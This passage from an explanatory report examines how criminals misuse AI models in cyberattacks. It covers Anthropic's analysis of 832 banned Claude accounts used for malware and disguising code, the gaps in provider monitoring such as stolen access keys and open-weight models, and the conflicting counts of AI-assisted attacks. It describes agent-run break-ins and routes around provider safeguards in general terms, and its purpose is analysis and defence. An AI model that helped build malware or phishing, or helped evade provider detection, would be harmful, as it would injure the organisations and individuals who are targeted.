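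This is a sensible compromise, since it lets providers be stricter with everyone else. But an identity check shows who someone is more reliably than what they intend. Anthropic describes a criminal who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have also earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If the claim is true, this person had a record of paid, legitimate security work. The number of users a programme admits also doesn't show how many honest defenders it turned away, and volunteers without an employer to vouch for them may find it hardest to qualify.

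### What a provider cannot see

Each provider can see only how its own models are used, so OpenAI could not follow the hackers connected with UTA0388 to DeepSeek. Sharing information narrows this gap only among companies that take part.

No provider can monitor how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The university's security team chose such a model because it kept names and internal addresses on the university's network, but criminals get the same privacy. Provider safeguards therefore matter most for work that downloadable models cannot yet do well, and the university experiment by Czybik and colleagues showed that small ones can already write effective tailored phishing messages.

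Stolen credentials get past even a careful identity check, because the provider sees a customer it has already approved. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain, among other targets.

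## How common attacks with AI are

AI companies and security firms publish cases because they are unusual, so even a long list of cases can't show how common attacks with AI are. Measuring that would require counting all attacks, with and without AI, and reliably identifying which ones used it. Nobody has published such a count.

Published estimates of how many attacks involve AI range from about 2% of fraud complaints to about 80% of ransomware attacks. Much of the spread comes from different definitions of an AI attack, and the 80% figure comes from a paper that MIT's business school withdrew. The attackers that AI companies catch commonly use AI to help with code and writing. Break-ins run largely by agents were a tiny share of known breaches in 2025.

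### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Guru and colleagues studied what attackers ask a model to do by summarising the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and matching the techniques in each summary to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of techniques, with a median of 16 techniques per account. An evening's work on one program could produce several observations, so the total is not a count of attacks.

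Accounts most often used Claude to develop attack capabilities (574 accounts, or 69%), and 560 of those were working on malware. About 65% of all accounts wanted help disguising files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. Most of the help therefore came before a break-in.

Real intrusions look quite different. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports disguised files or code in 27% of cases and the use of remote services, a common way to reach other machines, in 31%. Fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts (under 1.5%) used Claude for the usual remote services. Attackers may have preferred to do this step themselves, but many of the people behind these accounts probably never broke into anything and so had no network to move through.

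The 69% figure also depends on which product people used. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and people who choose a programming tool will mostly ask it for programs. The figure is therefore weak evidence about criminals who only want a translation.

### Reconnaissance and phishing

In ATT&CK, reconnaissance is research before a break-in, and discovery is searching the system afterwards. Guru and colleagues write that accounts used Claude for every ATT&CK tactic, but their text gives no share for reconnaissance. The nearest figure is for account discovery, in which an intruder lists the user accounts on a compromised system. Account discovery rose 8.9% between the first and second halves of the year, while phishing fell 8.6%.

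The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that attackers have moved on from phishing to more serious uses. That is possible, but a drop of 8.6% is small, and Guru and colleagues don't give the counts behind it. Phishers may also have moved to other models. Czybik and colleagues showed that small downloadable models can write effective tailored messages, so a phisher has little reason to risk a ban from Anthropic.

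Phishing was still a major use. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes an analysis of 793 accounts from an 11-month version of the same data. Of 837 observations about getting into a victim's systems, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting software flaws. These are shares of requests for help, so they don't show how many phishing messages the attackers sent or whether anyone fell for them.

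### What the risk score measures

The finding that alarmed people most was that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic rates each account out of 100:

score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Vulnerability covers how much the model could contribute to the harm, and which product the user used. Impact covers the actual or potential consequences.

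Anthropic's method adds the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them, so a zero for any part makes the total zero. Someone with clear criminal intent who builds working malware but has no known victim might score 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, which totals 60 under Anthropic's method and 0 under a traditional formula. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that they would notice such a person before anyone got hurt. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it means, as they acknowledge, that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

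The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the gap of 22.6 percentage points is nearly seven times its standard error. Better detection is a more plausible explanation, and Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. Anthropic's own classifiers supply part of the score, so a classifier that detects more can make the same behaviour look riskier. But requests for work inside networks also increased, which suggests that some of the change was real.

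"Medium or higher" also sounds more dangerous than it was, because Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts (at most seven) were rated high or critical. Almost all of the growth must therefore have been from low to medium. The GTG-1002 spies, who scored the full 100, were extremely unusual.

### Why these accounts cannot give a rate

Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to classify what they did. Some kinds of misuse leave much more detail than others, which could make attackers in the sample look more technical than attackers really are. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 accounts ask only for phishing text and 100 build malware. If 10% of the first group and 80% of the second leave enough detail, the sample contains 100 phishers and 80 malware builders. Malware builders then make up 44% of the sample, although they were only 9% of the 1,100 accounts.

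The sample also includes only attackers who use AI, so it cannot show what share of all attackers do. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their evidence is mostly about how the mix of banned accounts changed.

Mishcon de Reya points out that the study may also miss some of the most capable attackers, who may deliberately avoid Anthropic's models. The study is good evidence of the range of things attackers do with Claude, but not of how many attackers do them.

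### What breach investigators found

Verizon's wider report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, collected from investigators, insurers, police and public disclosures. Its researchers looked at how attackers got in and compared the pattern with Anthropic's accounts, but they did not check each breach for AI use.

Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. Verizon takes this as a sign that AI may not be making phishing of organisations more successful. The inference is reasonable but weak, because the share would also stay at 16% if AI doubled the number of breaches that start with phishing and other breaches doubled too. Verizon also leaves out fraud against individuals, where fluent messages in the victim's language could matter most.

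Verizon also checked whether AI was helping attackers use rare techniques. For each technique the accounts had asked about, Verizon counted the known malicious programs that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Attackers were mostly getting help with techniques that defenders had seen many times before. That help can still lead to serious damage if it lets people use common techniques they couldn't use before.

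Mandiant based its report on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. In the company's summary, *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". He attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

Mandiant's assessment is valuable because its investigators examine real break-ins, but the company did not publish a count of cases with and without AI. Being fooled by an AI-written email also counts as a human failure, and investigators usually can't tell whether AI wrote an email. Mandiant's clients are organisations that call in professional investigators, so small firms and individuals are probably underrepresented.

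The way attackers approached people is more informative. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), attackers got in through phishing emails in 14% of intrusions in 2024 and only 6% in 2025. Voice phishing, which is done by phone, rose to 11%. If AI-written emails were transforming these attacks, we would expect email phishing to grow relative to voice phishing, because a phone call takes a person's time and an email takes hardly any. Kutscher thinks attackers switched because automated email defences had improved. Mandiant doesn't attribute the rise in phone calls to synthetic voices.

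Verizon found no such fall in phishing, probably because the two companies see different victims and define the categories differently. *Engineered Persuasion* describes the same problem in industry statistics generally, and concludes that they can't reliably show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

The speed of an attack can also wrongly suggest that an AI agent carried it out. Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group getting access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop to the first group now installing the second group's tools during the original break-in, which doesn't require AI.

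### How 31% became a figure about AI

Software flaws were the most common way in for attackers, accounting for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's report, up from 20% a year earlier. Some readers mistook this figure for the share of breaches involving AI. Hackread claimed in the headline of its *Verizon DBIR* story that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, made the same mistake in the full title of its *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

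Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), made the mistake easy. Its opening summary puts the 31% in the same sentence as a claim that AI is speeding up attacks from months to hours. The full report has no figure for how many of those breaches involved AI.

AI may have contributed to the rise, since a third of the requests about getting into systems concerned software flaws. But Verizon had also got better at collecting data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. One campaign that uses a single flaw against hundreds of organisations can raise the figure substantially, whether a person or AI found the flaw.

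### Fraud complaints that mention AI

The FBI's count is the main official figure for fraud. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land. Complaints linked to AI made up 2.2% of the total (22,364) and 4.3% of the losses ($893 million).

The average loss in an AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Much of the difference could come from the type of fraud, so it doesn't show that AI makes fraud twice as profitable. Investment fraud, where losses tend to be large, accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, or 71%, but only 41% of losses across all complaints, based on the $8.6 billion the centre (IC3) lists for it.

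The bigger problem is that the FBI identifies AI use from complainants' statements and the keywords they use, according to a comment to The Register quoted by Shadow AI Watch. A victim who chatted with a model for two months and never suspected it will not mention AI, so the count probably misses most such cases. The count can also include scams that didn't use AI, because someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" fund may mention AI even if people wrote every message.

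The 2.2% is therefore best read as the share of complainants who mentioned AI. The share of frauds that involve AI is very likely higher, especially since all 34 scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT. The complaints aren't enough to tell how much higher it is.

### Counting messages written by AI

Researchers can also use software to detect AI-written text in a large collection of emails. A team from Columbia University and the University of Chicago did this with Barracuda Networks, which described the results in *Half the Spam in Your Inbox Is Generated by AI* (2025). The team analysed unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. To estimate how often their detector mistook human writing for AI writing, they assumed that people had written the messages sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

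By April 2025 the detector classified 51% of spam as AI-generated, but only 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which the attacker poses as someone like a manager or supplier to get a payment. Most spam is advertising or crude fraud, while business email compromise is much closer to spear phishing. Attackers had apparently adopted AI faster for spam, which is less of a threat to each recipient.

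The method gives a real denominator, which most other measures lack, but it has two weaknesses. A detector can't reliably distinguish a message that a model wrote from one that a person wrote and a model corrected. The method also counts messages rather than senders, so the total could change substantially if a few large spammers switch to AI. Verizon mentions an earlier finding that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, but without the starting level, that could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 25% to 50%.

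### What criminals buy and sell

Criminal markets show what attackers are doing before they reach a victim. *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the security company ReliaQuest tracked cybercriminals' use of AI for about two years. In 2024 criminals mainly used AI to polish phishing emails and write simple scripts. By mid-2025 a market for AI tools and deepfake services was growing, and by June 2026 criminals treated AI as ordinary equipment to buy and fit into their existing work.

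ReliaQuest concluded that AI made attacks cheaper and faster but hadn't fundamentally changed how intruders operate. It also reviewed real incidents for signs of AI use, such as the style of phishing pages and code. Muncaster's article doesn't give the number of incidents reviewed or the share that involved AI, so the trend is believable but its size is unknown.

Evidence from markets has its own biases, because sellers exaggerate, buyers may never use what they buy, and people who run an open model on their own computers don't need to buy anything. In some "AI" incidents, the attacker doesn't use AI. ReliaQuest includes cases where criminals tricked people into installing fake copies of popular AI products, and Mandiant likewise lists AI-themed lures and thefts of logins for AI services. A careless count could include all of these as attacks with AI.

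### The withdrawn claim about ransomware

The best-known bad count of AI attacks comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper from a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors worked for MIT and two for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

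The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded incidents. The paper lists eight ransomware groups that it calls AI-enabled, with the number of incidents for each:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

The paper therefore counted every incident by a listed group as an AI attack, without checking each one for signs of AI. If a member of LockBit, the largest group, had once asked a chatbot to correct an email, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would have counted as AI attacks.

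The evidence that the groups used AI at all was also thin. For Akira, with 314 incidents, the paper cites a web page whose title says the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That is a prediction about the year after the incidents. For four other groups, including LockBit, it cites general US government advisories about the group. Only the source for the smallest, Funksec, has a title that describes the group as powered by AI. Counting Funksec alone would give:

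74 ÷ 2,811 ≈ 2.6%

Even this would assume that Funksec used AI in each of its attacks. Elsewhere, the paper cites WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although both were 2017 programs that spread by following fixed instructions.

The claim circulated for months before it drew much criticism. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) presented the 80.83% figure as a finding from "comprehensive, real-world data". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont then dismissed the MIT Sloan paper behind the figure as almost complete nonsense with no proof, and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked its methods. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism.

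Techzine reports that specialists objected mainly because they could not see how the authors had determined that AI was involved. MIT Sloan also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The withdrawal leaves ransomware gangs' use of AI in those two years unmeasured, but it doesn't show that they avoid AI.

### From 80% to 0.1%

Accurate counts of attacks with AI will differ widely depending on what they include. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of one phishing email, then breaks into a company and steals its files by hand. A count of attacks that used AI in any way would include this one. A count of messages written by AI might include the email, depending on how much the chatbot changed. A count of attacks run by an agent would leave this attack out.

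| What counts | Result | Out of | How AI was identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group had supposedly used AI | 81% (withdrawn) | 2,811 ransomware incidents | a label for the whole group |
| Attackers used AI somewhere in the breach | about 25% | 602 breached organisations | IBM's study of the organisations |
| AI wrote the message | 51% | spam in April 2025 | text detector |
| AI wrote the message | 14% | business email compromise in April 2025 | text detector |
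| The victim mentioned AI | 2.2% | 1,008,597 complaints to the FBI | statements and keywords |
| An agent ran much of the break-in | about 0.1%, as a minimum | roughly 22,000 breaches | published cases |

The 25% figure comes from IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations, described in ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. If these were a random sample, the sampling error would be about 3.5 percentage points. The greater uncertainty is how a breached organisation would know that the attacker had used AI.

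The last row is a rough calculation. The main published cases in the period Verizon covers were the extortionist GTG-2002, who targeted at least 17 organisations, and GTG-1002, which broke into a handful. If all 17 targets were breached and a handful means five, there were 22 victims, or 0.1% of 22,000. These victims may not be in Verizon's data, and a person still directed much of the extortionist's work. Even if ten times as many cases went unpublished, the share would be only about 1%.

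People who think uptake is large can point to the range of attackers who use AI, including spies, extortionists, romance scammers and spammers. Nearly every method of counting misses some of them, which makes the figures too low. If any use of AI counts, this view is probably right, and a true share well above the FBI's 2.2% would not be surprising.

The evidence on results better supports those who think the danger is exaggerated. Phishing did not take a larger share of breaches in either Verizon's or Mandiant's data, attackers mostly asked Claude for help with familiar techniques, and the most dramatic statistic lost credibility once people read how it was produced. Many of the organisations that publish figures also sell protection against AI attacks. But a flat share of breaches doesn't rule out a rise in the number of attacks, or in attacks on private individuals.

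The breach data are also old for such a fast-changing subject. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December 2025, before the agent-run break-ins that Google and Unit 42 investigated in 2026. Verizon's researchers warned that their assessment of AI might be out of date by publication. The low figure for agents covers only 2025, and there is no comparable count yet for 2026.
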